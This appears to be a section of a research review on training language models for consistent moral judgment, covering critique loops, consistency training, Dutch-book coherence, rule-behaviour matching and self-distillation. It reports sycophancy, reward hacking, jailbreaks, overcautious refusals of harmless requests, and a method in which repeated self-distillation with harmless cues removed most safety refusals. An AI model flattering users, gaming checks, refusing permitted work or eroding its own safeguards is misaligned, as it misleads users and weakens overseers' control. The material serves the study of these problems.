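Agolli imagines an AI agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but does not identify a mistake. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but continues to believe it. Some philosophers think the warning removes the justification for the belief, so the agent should give it up. Others think the agent should reject the warning because its original reasoning was sound, and a third group thinks it may rationally keep the belief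 while accepting the warning.

A developer could avoid this dispute by arguing that an agent that can't tell good warnings from bad ones will do best by following them all, if most are right. Agolli accepts this argument but points out that an agent may have information it can't use when assessing itself. For example, researchers have found that a simple program that reads a model's internal states can detect the model's errors more accurately than the model can when asked.

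Agolli's numerical example has 1,000 conclusions, all of which have received a warning, and only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. An internal signal that influences whether the agent keeps a conclusion is present for 95 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900. The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal and relies instead on a separate check.

| Internal signal | Separate check | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
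|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 |

If the agent keeps a conclusion whenever the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones. Agolli awards a point for each sound conclusion and subtracts one for each defective conclusion, so the agent scores 50. The self-assessment approves a conclusion only when the separate check is favourable, and it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. Even so, letting it overrule the agent would lower the score to 37. This would change the outcome only in the second row of the table, where the self-assessment rejects 101 conclusions that the agent would keep, and 57 of these are sound.

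Whether a model should obey a critic therefore depends on how often the critic is right when it disagrees with the draft, rather than on its overall accuracy. Agolli proposes that an objection should prompt further investigation, and should force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that such withdrawals improve the results. Thomson treated the conflict over the bystander in much the same way.

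Agolli also warns against rewarding a model simply for agreeing with its own assessments. Training could produce agreement by improving the model's conclusions or by teaching it to approve whatever it concludes. The second may have happened in Bell and colleagues' fine-tuned models, whose self-evaluations seem to have missed problems in their answers.

The example shows what is possible, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has found a current model with exactly this structure. The critic in the example lacks information, whereas the critic in the self-critique experiments may share the author's faults. To extend Agolli's reasoning to that problem, suppose a model writes 100 moral answers and 30 of them reflect a prejudice. Because the critic shares the prejudice, it objects to only 6 of those 30. It also objects to 7 of the 70 sound answers, because the prejudice makes them seem wrong.

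An answer that the critic objects to has a 6 in 13 chance of being prejudiced, or about 46%, compared with 30% for all answers, so an objection is a reason to look again. But if the model reverses its verdict after every objection, it corrects 6 answers and makes 7 others prejudiced, which raises the total from 30 to 31. If the critic shared the prejudice more fully and objected to only 3 of the 30 prejudiced answers, the chance would be 3 in 10, the same as for all answers, and its objections would give the model no reason to revise.

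Applying Agolli's proposal requires finding out which of the disputed answers were sound. An engineer can test software for a security flaw, but for the bystander at the switch, a developer can only ask people to judge a sample of the answers on which the draft and the critique disagree. If the judges mostly agree with one another, as they presumably would about the neighbour's wifi, she can learn whether the critique should override the draft. If they are divided, she has no such evidence, and a loop that always revises after an objection will adopt the critique's position anyway.

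## Experiments on consistency among a model's judgments

Consistency training makes a model's answers match without using a constitution or a critic. Answers can match in three ways, and a model that is consistent in one way may still be inconsistent in the other two.

### Wording, logic and like cases

A model has wording consistency if it gives the same answer when a question changes in ways that should not matter. If it judges that Thomson's bystander may throw the switch, it should still do so when the options appear in a different order or the user mentions having had coffee. A model has logical consistency if its answers to related questions can all be true together, so it can't judge both that the bystander may throw the switch and that throwing it is wrong. Case consistency means giving similar verdicts on morally similar cases. If a bystander may divert a trolley from five people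 towards one, perhaps a farmer may divert a flood from five houses towards one.

A model that answers "yes" to every question has perfect wording consistency, but it will agree both that the bystander may throw the switch and that he must not. A model that always permits diverting the trolley and always forbids diverting the flood may be consistent in wording and logic, since its two verdicts are about different events. It fails on case consistency only if the trolley and the flood have no morally relevant difference. A model can also treat like cases alike when asked in English but reverse all its verdicts when asked in Russian.

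Logic settles whether two answers contradict each other, but someone has to decide which details are irrelevant and which cases are alike. Suppose the workman on the side track in a trolley problem is the bystander's brother. A developer who thinks morality is impartial would train the model to ignore this, while one who thinks people owe more to their families would not. A rule about which answers should match can therefore contain an unstated moral principle.

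### Training on the plain answer

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) addresses consistency across prompt wordings, out of concern that a hint in the prompt could change a model's answer without the model mentioning it. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote that an oil spill reduces the nutrients available to plants and chose option A. When the prompt hinted at option B, it wrote that the oil would break down and increase the nutrients.

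The researchers used the model's response to the original prompt as the standard. They collected GPT-3.5's reasoning and answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, then added a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option was correct and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway. Some of the random suggestions were right, so the model learned to disregard suggestions rather than oppose them. The training did not require knowing the correct answers.

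For a plain answer y made up of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁ to yₙ, the loss that training reduces is

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model, reading the altered prompt, gives a high probability to each successive token of its plain answer.

The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pointed towards it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of extra training on its own plain answers, but with plain prompts.

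| Influence | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| The prompt includes a bad argument for an option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
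| The order of two options changes | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Training the model against one kind of suggestion also made it resist several others. Its average susceptibility to the eight influences it had not trained on fell from 43% to 27%. The control's fell to 38%, so about a third of the improvement may have come from further training on the model's own answers rather than from the altered prompts.

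The last row shows that wording consistency can be specific to one kind of change. The model had learned to ignore users' suggestions almost completely, but reversing two options still changed its choice about half the time. Chua and colleagues suggest that reordering the options adds no text that the model could learn to ignore. There is also no plain version to use as the target, because neither order is more neutral than the other.

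Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, and a jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the model will comply. They also tried matching the model's internal activity instead of its words. If h(p) stands for the numbers a model computes at one layer and one position while reading prompt p, this version minimises the average of

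‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. The subscript marks the original model, whose activity stays fixed as the target. In a preliminary test, Irpan and colleagues copied the plain prompt's activity directly into a small Gemma model while it read the altered prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

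Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally, but the one that matches words worked better against jailbreaks. Training on plain answers did not lower accuracy on a general knowledge test, and it slightly raised the scores of the two largest Gemma models. Training on answers from an older, weaker model generally gave worse results on both sycophancy and knowledge, which is a good reason to use a model's own current answers as the target.

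This target resembles Rawls's considered judgments, since the model gives its plain answers without pressure from a user. But these methods only examine the circumstances of an answer, so they do not remove a prejudice that already appears in the plain answer. Irpan and colleagues similarly say that consistency training strengthens good behaviour a model already has but does not teach it new good behaviour.

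### Agreement with a bad target

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on plain prompts and 60% of the time when users suggest answers. If training makes it always give the same answer with a suggestion as without one, it will be right 80% of the time in both conditions. Now suppose a second model is right 40% of the time on plain prompts and 60% of the time when users suggest answers. The same training would lower its accuracy with suggestions to 40%. Both models would receive a perfect consistency score.

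With factual questions, a developer can tell which of these situations she is in by checking a sample of plain answers. With moral questions, she may also be wrong that the user's addition is irrelevant. A user who says "I think it would be wrong to tell her" may only be applying pressure, but he may also know the person and have noticed something the model's plain answer leaves out.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same consistency training methods reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task, but consistently amplified sycophancy. The paper's explanation is that reward hacks are narrow tricks that vary from case to case, while agreeing with the user is a stable strategy that works everywhere. When a smaller and a larger model labelled identical prompts, their labels diverged about ten times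 as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two behaviours also differ in other ways.

The finding is compatible with the results of Chua and Irpan, who took their targets from prompts that did not contain the user's opinion. If all the prompts that a method compares contain the opinion, a sycophantic model will already give matching answers, and training for consistency has nothing to correct. A widespread moral prejudice could survive in the same way, because the occasional good answer would be the inconsistent one.

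### Betting against a model's probabilities

Logical consistency is easiest to measure when a model states probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone's probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent, in the sense that they all fit a single probability distribution, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. (Coherence as Qiu and colleagues define it is different, because it measures how well a set of answers predicts itself.)

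Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, bᵢ the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ equal to 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Their measure of incoherence is

max over bets of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

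This is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. It also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where distance is the largest change to any one probability.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each separate range for about 0.261 in total and sell a third of a unit of the combined range for about 0.272. The bettor keeps about 0.011 whatever the return is, because the payments cancel if it lands in either range and nobody pays anything if it doesn't.

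The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers 95% of the time when Andrews and Sarkar repeated the questions, so its remaining incoherence was mostly stable rather than random. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt instead of separately, its incoherence almost disappeared.

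Irrelevant wording also damaged logical consistency. Adding a note such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%" could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by an order of magnitude. If the note pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses bets to separate wording consistency from logical consistency. One of its tests prices the same event under two descriptions, and any difference between the prices is a failure of wording consistency. Its other tests check logical relations, such as whether probabilities add up correctly.

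Andrews and Sarkar only measured incoherence, but they proposed using the guaranteed profit as a training signal. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried this on small models. He took pairs consisting of a claim and its negation, and pairs that asked about the same claim as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Training minimised

task loss + λ × guaranteed profit

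where the task loss rewarded correct answers to factual questions and λ set the weight of the penalty. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is |p + q − 1| / 2.

In the first experiment, the median profit on negations fell from 0.237 in the untrained model to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, it fell because the model's probabilities no longer tracked the truth, and accuracy on simple chains of inference fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the facts.

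He then added a penalty of μ(p − t)², with weight μ, for claims whose truth value t he knew. Eight of ten runs now avoided collapse. Accuracy on new facts averaged 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% of models trained without the betting penalty, and the median profit on negations was 0.0015. The truth penalty alone did not bring the Russian and English answers closer together, so the betting penalty had an effect of its own. Dragonevskiy worked alone and his paper has not had outside peer review, but the collapsed runs are still a useful warning because they count against his own method.

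His tests of untrained models also show that a model can be logically consistent without being consistent across wordings. Within a single question format, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model allowed a median profit of only 0.0001. Between the two formats, the average profit was 0.064, and 13% of claims allowed a profit above 0.25. Even the near-perfect score within one format is suspect, because the model was almost certain of nearly every answer, and a model that is certain of every claim will pass many logical tests, though not the test on negations.

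Dragonevskiy offers a mathematical reason for the difference between formats. Suppose two authors contribute equally to the training text, one asserting a claim and the other denying it, and each writes 70% of their text in their own style and 30% in the other's. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. Someone who buys a bet on the claim from the model at 0.3 and sells it back at 0.7 gains 0.4 whether the claim is true or not. More text of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency, as with the contradictions that Betz and Richardson found. If religious and secular writers differ in both vocabulary and moral views, a model could likewise give different moral verdicts depending on the vocabulary of the question.

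### Coherent and wrong

Coherence arguably improves accuracy, because for any incoherent set of probabilities, the nearest coherent set (measured by squared distance) has a lower squared error whatever the truth is. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. If the claim is true, the total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it is false, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.72.

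The improvement is certain but small, and it depends on moving to the nearest coherent pair. A model that moved to 0.9 and 0.1 would be equally safe from a Dutch book, but if the claim were false, its error would be 1.62, more than twice what it was when the model contradicted itself. A training signal that only removes the bettor's profit rewards both pairs equally. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs ended at coherent positions that were far from the truth.

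Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can guarantee a profit by betting on logical relations among her forecasts, although anyone who bets against her on the stocks themselves will probably make money. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about a coherent believer in a flat earth. Both will lose money when their bets are settled, but no event will ever settle a bet that slavery is permissible. Someone who is certain that it is permissible, and gives no probability to the opposite, can never be Dutch-booked.

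Dragonevskiy's remedy was to supply claims of known truth. For moral claims, a developer would have to decide which to count as true, and her decisions would do much to determine the model's values. De Finetti's theorem also constrains only beliefs, not desires, so a cruel person with coherent probabilities is as safe from a Dutch book as a kind one.

### Matching rules to behaviour

Case consistency is harder to train because someone has to decide which cases are alike. One option is to use the model's own stated rules. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handled a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it a request of that kind. The model said it would refuse such requests but wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. In training, copies of the model with different ethical outlooks scored whether each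 response followed the stated rule.

A mismatch can be removed from either side, so Pres and colleagues combined two losses:

L = λ · L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) · L(explanation)

With λ at 1, training changes the responses to fit the rules. With λ at 0, it changes the rules to fit the responses, and with λ at 0.5, it does both. This is unusually close to the two steps that Rechnitzer describes, since training can revise the model's principles as well as its judgments.

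Changing the rules made them much more informative. Gemini read each rule and wrote requests that the rule implied the model would refuse. The original model refused 36% of the requests written from its rules. After training on explanations alone, it refused 92%, and it still complied with 99% of the requests that its rules implied it would accept. Changing the responses made the model safer instead. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless messages rose from 1% to 10%. Changing both the rules and the responses reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 3.5% and kept most of the improvement in the rules.

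It is unclear how much the stated rules contributed to the safer behaviour. A comparison model, whose judge saw the responses without any rule, did slightly better at refusing what Gemini expected it to refuse than the model trained to follow its rules. Pres and colleagues suggest that a stated rule may sometimes cover less than the model has already learned about how it should respond.

They also found that a model could satisfy the objective trivially, since a model that claims to refuse everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. In early attempts, models often reported that their principle was "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues had to ask for specific rules, penalise needless refusals, limit how far the model could drift, and include requests on both sides of each rule's boundary. With Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused, vague rules scored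 as well as precise ones because nothing tested them.

Even a precise rule may be a bad principle. Pres and colleagues count a rule as good if it helps someone predict what the model will do. By this standard, "I refuse any prompt containing the word 'bomb'" is an excellent explanation if it is accurate, although they note that it would not be a useful policy. *Self-CTRL* adjusts the model's rules and responses to each other, but neither change requires a reason of the kind that led Thomson to give up her verdict.

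### A tournament of moral arguments

Researchers can also reward a model for its reasons. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hypothesised that a model that argues better about moral dilemmas will also judge them better. They built on *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by Yuan and colleagues (2024), in which a model scores several of its own answers, learns to prefer the ones it scored highest, and repeats the process. In their experiment, the model ranked moral arguments. The reward was for the quality of the argument, so any improvement in the consistency of the model's verdicts would be a by-product.

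De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model translated the two duties in each dilemma into logical formulas. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The researchers paired each of these with each of five ethical theories (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts.

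The model, a version of Gemma 4 that they call 4B, wrote eight arguments for each prompt. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If it preferred a different argument when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. From these results, a statistical model estimated a strength s for each argument, assuming that

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν · exp(sⱼ))

where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. Each argument's reward was its strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others in its group. Training then favoured arguments that scored above the average of the other seven. It adjusted only the visible answers, not the reasoning that the model wrote before them.

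The trained model's writing sounded more like a verdict under all five ethical theories, with "must" and "should" appearing more often and "because" and "although" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested it on moral questions it had not trained on. They also gave the original model four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to demonstrate the desired behaviour. The table gives percentages.

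| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original with random examples | Original with chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options change places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | Not compared | Not compared |

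Training more than halved how often the model changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas. The model also recognised ambiguity slightly more often than before, so the drop was not due to a failure to detect moral conflict. On the other tests, however, it remained about as sycophantic, became somewhat more likely to accept a user's framing, and did worse on the fables.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat moral sycophancy as a measure of validity, but it is also a failure of case consistency. The test presents a conflict from one person's side and then from the other's, and a sycophantic model tells each person that they are in the right. The trained model therefore gave more consistent answers when the order of two options was swapped, but not when the same conflict was presented from the other person's side.

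The training also made the model a less decisive judge. On pairs of arguments that people had rated, the original model gave no stable preference in 33.5% of cases, either because it declared a tie or because its choice depended on the order of the arguments. After training, this rose to 47.3%. When they did give a stable preference, both versions agreed with human raters about 82% of the time. The training therefore made the model more sensitive to order when it compared arguments, although it had made it less so when it gave moral verdicts. Over more rounds of training, the model would also have had fewer clear preferences to learn from.

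Two further runs each changed one part of the design. One replaced the dilemmas from novels with dilemmas invented by a model, and the other also trained the hidden reasoning. Both kept nearly all the improvement in stability but were more sycophantic than the main run, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points. Training the reasoning recovered 2.1 points of accuracy on the fables, though accuracy was still below the original model's, and raised acceptance of users' framing by another 5.8 points. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on using dilemmas from novels or on leaving the reasoning untrained.

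The results for worked examples show how easily a model can acquire this kind of stability. Even four random examples reduced changes of verdict more than the whole tournament did, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 81.4%. Examples that people had selected to reduce sycophancy did reduce it, but they also led the model to call 32 of 587 fairly clear dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 originally. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is often the one the user has supplied.

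The experiment used only one small model and trained each version once. A larger untrained model gave stable preferences between arguments far more often, so a better judge might have produced different results. No run used a fixed, separate judge, so the experiment can't show whether the problem comes from self-judgment or from rewarding arguments in general. The models scored framing acceptance themselves. When the larger model scored it, the rates were 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, so the increase is more reliable than the exact rates.

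The measures of validity are also debatable. Accepting a user's framing is a mistake only if the framing is wrong, and the fable test counts only one moral per story as correct. The check for genuine dilemmas treats every duty as absolute, so it can show that a person can't both keep a promise and prevent a serious harm, but it can't show that preventing the harm matters more.

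## Experiments with self-distillation

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that four worked examples in a prompt made their model's verdicts more stable than a training run did, but this kind of gain is lost when the prompt is removed. Self-distillation can preserve it by training the model to respond without the prompt as it does with it. When the prompt contains a constitution, the model learns to make the judgments it would make with the principles in front of it, even when they are absent.

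People form moral habits in a similar way. Someone who has thought hard about promises eventually keeps them without reviewing her reasons, though she can usually recall those reasons when a difficult case comes up. Self-distillation copies the answers but doesn't ensure that the model could reconstruct the reasons. In recent experiments, it has made models follow a safety policy more reliably than they did with the policy in their prompts. But researchers have removed most of a model's refusals by repeating the process with a harmless-looking cue.

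### Context distillation and its two losses

The method began as context distillation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues trained a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one that asked it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Snell and colleagues proposed a general version in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), and Meta later used context distillation in the safety training of Llama 2. These methods typically copied the effect of one fixed context. Researchers now also use contexts that change with each answer, such as the user's reaction to that answer.

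Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, set out the two standard losses. At each position t in an answer, let Tₜ be the probabilities that the teacher, which can see the extra context, gives to each possible next token. Let Sₜ be the probabilities that the student gives without the context. Both have read the same prompt and the same answer so far. The losses are

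off-policy loss = average over the teacher's answers of Σₜ KL(Tₜ ‖ Sₜ)

on-policy loss = average over the student's answers of Σₜ KL(Sₜ ‖ Tₜ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A · log₂(A / B), summed over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

In off-policy training, the teacher generates the answer, and the loss measures how badly the student predicts each token. In on-policy training, the student generates the answer, and the loss is high where the student assigns high probability to tokens that the teacher considers improbable. Training therefore corrects answers the student actually gives. In both versions, each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the context.

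On-policy training can push very hard against anything the teacher would almost never write, including a good explanation, because of the direction in which it measures divergence. Suppose a student is equally likely to begin an answer with a refusal or an explanation, while the teacher, given a cautious constitution, begins with a refusal 98% of the time. The off-policy divergence at that position is 0.86 bits and the on-policy divergence is 1.84 bits. As the teacher's probability of explaining falls towards zero, the off-policy divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the on-policy divergence grows without limit.

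### Constitutions and policies as context

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, when they tried on-policy distillation with a safety constitution. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images and text, on about 9,000 prompts, more than half of them about safety. The model became safer but much less helpful. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why animal welfare organisations condemn them, while the trained model began by declining to help.

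The researchers found that the student's answers shared very few words with the constitution, so it was not copying phrases from it. The teacher had become terse and cautious once it had the constitution in its prompt, and the on-policy loss exaggerated this. They explain the effect with a simple model in which every answer has one coordinate for safety and another for expressiveness. A number ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how far the two directions overlap inside the model. Pushing an answer away from unsafe territory with a force of 1 changes its expressiveness by ρ / (1 − ρ²). If ρ is zero, expressiveness stays the same. If ρ is −0.5, it falls by 0.67, and if ρ is −0.8, by 2.22. The formula shows how a demand for safety could shorten answers even without a demand for brevity, but the derivation assumes that the overlap is negative.

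Wen, Liu and colleagues then added a stage to train the teacher before distillation. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher learned to reproduce the original model's answers to ordinary questions. For safety questions, it learned from larger models' answers that the original model had rewritten. The researchers did not update the teacher after that. The table gives results for the original model, the plain method and the method with the added stage. The first two columns show how often judges preferred each model to the original on BeaverTails-V, a safety test with images, so 50 means no change. The other columns give safety scores on two more tests.

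| Model | Safety preferred | Helpfulness preferred | VLSBench | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| Plain distillation | 64.5 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 91.7 |
| With a prepared teacher | 77.8 | 81.3 | 98.8 | 81.1 |

The repaired method lost some safety on VLGuard but restored the helpfulness that the plain method had destroyed. Its results also depended on how the researchers prepared the teacher. When they trained the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two, the student's safety score fell from 77.8 to 55.7. When they left out the original model's own answers, its score on a visual mathematics test fell from 72.7 to 64.6. Those answers kept the teacher close to the original model, as a faithfulness score would. However, the method also used answers from larger models, so the improvement did not come entirely from the model itself.

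Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, began with a written safety policy and no example answers. GPT-5.4 wrote requests that would violate the policy. For each request, the model answered once with the policy in its prompt and once without, and the researchers calculated

s = (average log-probability of its own answer) − (average log-probability of the policy-guided answer)

using the student's probabilities for both. A high s means that the policy would change the answer a great deal. They kept the requests with the highest scores and trained on-policy for 50 steps.

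The next table compares three models in their original form, with the policy in the prompt, and after training, without the policy in the prompt. "Attacks" is the average share of harmful requests that succeeded on four tests, some of which disguise the request. "Harmless" is the share of requests that the model answered fully on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Attacks: original | Attacks: policy in prompt | Attacks: trained | Harmless: original | Harmless: policy in prompt | Harmless: trained |
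|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 92.0% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5% | 19.3% | 7.0% | 94.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.9% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 96.4% | 82.4% | 90.4% |

The trained models did better on both counts than the same models given the policy. Their average scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics rose slightly. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B for medicine, law and finance. Its answers became less harmful in all three fields, and its professional knowledge declined little or not at all. This is strong evidence that self-distillation can make a model follow a rule habitually without making it indiscriminately cautious.

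PolicyAlign is weaker evidence about moral judgment. The requests with the highest scores are those on which the model's judgment and the policy conflict most. Thomson responded to such conflicts by looking for more cases, whereas PolicyAlign resolves every one in favour of the policy. Wu and colleagues also assume that the policy is clear, though they acknowledge that real policies may be ambiguous or overlap. If a policy is ambiguous, the student will inherit whatever interpretation the teacher applies.

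### Learning from users and from self-description

The extra context can also come from the people a model is talking to. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used each user's next message as the context for judging the answer before it. For each token in the answer, they calculated

log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

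and made the token more likely if the difference was positive and less likely if it was negative. In one example, a user asked the model to rewrite a draft email in a formal tone. With that request in view, the model gave much lower probabilities to words such as "Hey" in its first draft, so training discouraged them.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which supplied about 50,000 follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test that compares its answers with another model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the first test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding questions. When they picked the conversations at random instead of using a set rich in feedback, Qwen3-8B's gains were smaller, and its score on the hard questions fell a little. The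 tests did not examine moral judgment.

An experiment on personal preferences suggests that the loop converges to whatever the current user wants. A simulated user wanted concise and casual summaries, and after 50 exchanges a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. A user would want this from a writing assistant, but the model would adopt a moral opinion just as readily and drop it when the next user disagreed. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish benign influence from manipulation, and suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses to interpret feedback.

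*Open Character Training* (2025) starts with a constitution for an assistant's persona and adds synthetic introspective text, in which the model reflects on its own character. According to the paper, this text improved the results, possibly because it helped the model learn nuances of character that the constitution did not contain.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to letting a model elaborate its own principles. When the model adds a nuance that goes beyond the constitution, it might be a sensible interpretation or something the model made up, and training reinforces it either way. The developers used models as classifiers to evaluate the results. They say this may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend adding human raters. They also propose varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective text to find out why it works.

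### A harmless cue, repeated

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested recursive self-distillation on Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, two openly available models with safety training. They gave the models 20 harmful requests. Qwen3 refused nearly all outright. Phi-4 refused some and redirected others to safer subjects, though a few of its answers were less strict. For example, it gave general privacy advice when asked how to hide evidence of a crime.

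The teacher received each request with one extra phrase, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither phrase is an instruction to comply, and adding them to the original models' prompts did not make the models comply with harmful requests more often. At each step, the model wrote a new answer to one of the 20 requests, and a single update moved the student towards the teacher. The updated model then served as both student and teacher for the next request.

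Compliance rose steeply on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the 20 used in training. With "Excellent" as the cue, off-policy training raised the share of requests that the model answered from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. With "I like Owls", Phi-4's share rose to 89%. On-policy training had a smaller but still serious effect, raising the share to between 47% and 57% for the two models with "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". Off-policy training also used a higher learning rate, so the type of loss may not explain the whole gap.

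As a control, the researchers used the cue "Do not help with my request". It lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged, so repeated self-distillation does not always reduce refusals. They then replaced the fixed phrases with feedback from a simulated user, another model told to accept refusals and be positive. The simulated user at first praised Qwen3 for declining, but Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% with off-policy training and 55% with on-policy training.

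This is partly because the simulated user in the on-policy version had to react positively to whatever the model wrote. It would praise a refusal and, later, an unsafe answer, so its praise carried no information about which answer was better. In off-policy training, the simulated user did not judge answers and only expressed a preference for clear and accessible explanations before the model wrote one.

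Larger models deteriorated more when Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy experiment with "Excellent" on Qwen3 models of six sizes. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, with 32 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more to their context, which gives self-distillation a larger effect to amplify. Smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise.

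The choice of training requests affected compliance. In preliminary tests, for which the researchers give no figures, training on random harmless questions did not raise compliance. Mixing such questions with harmful requests only partly prevented the increase. With 5 harmful requests and 15 harmless questions, compliance after off-policy training reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4. After on-policy training with the same mixture, Phi-4 reached 75%, but Qwen3 fell to 14%, below its starting point. Harmless questions that the researchers selected to raise compliance did raise it, so the null result applies only to questions chosen at random.

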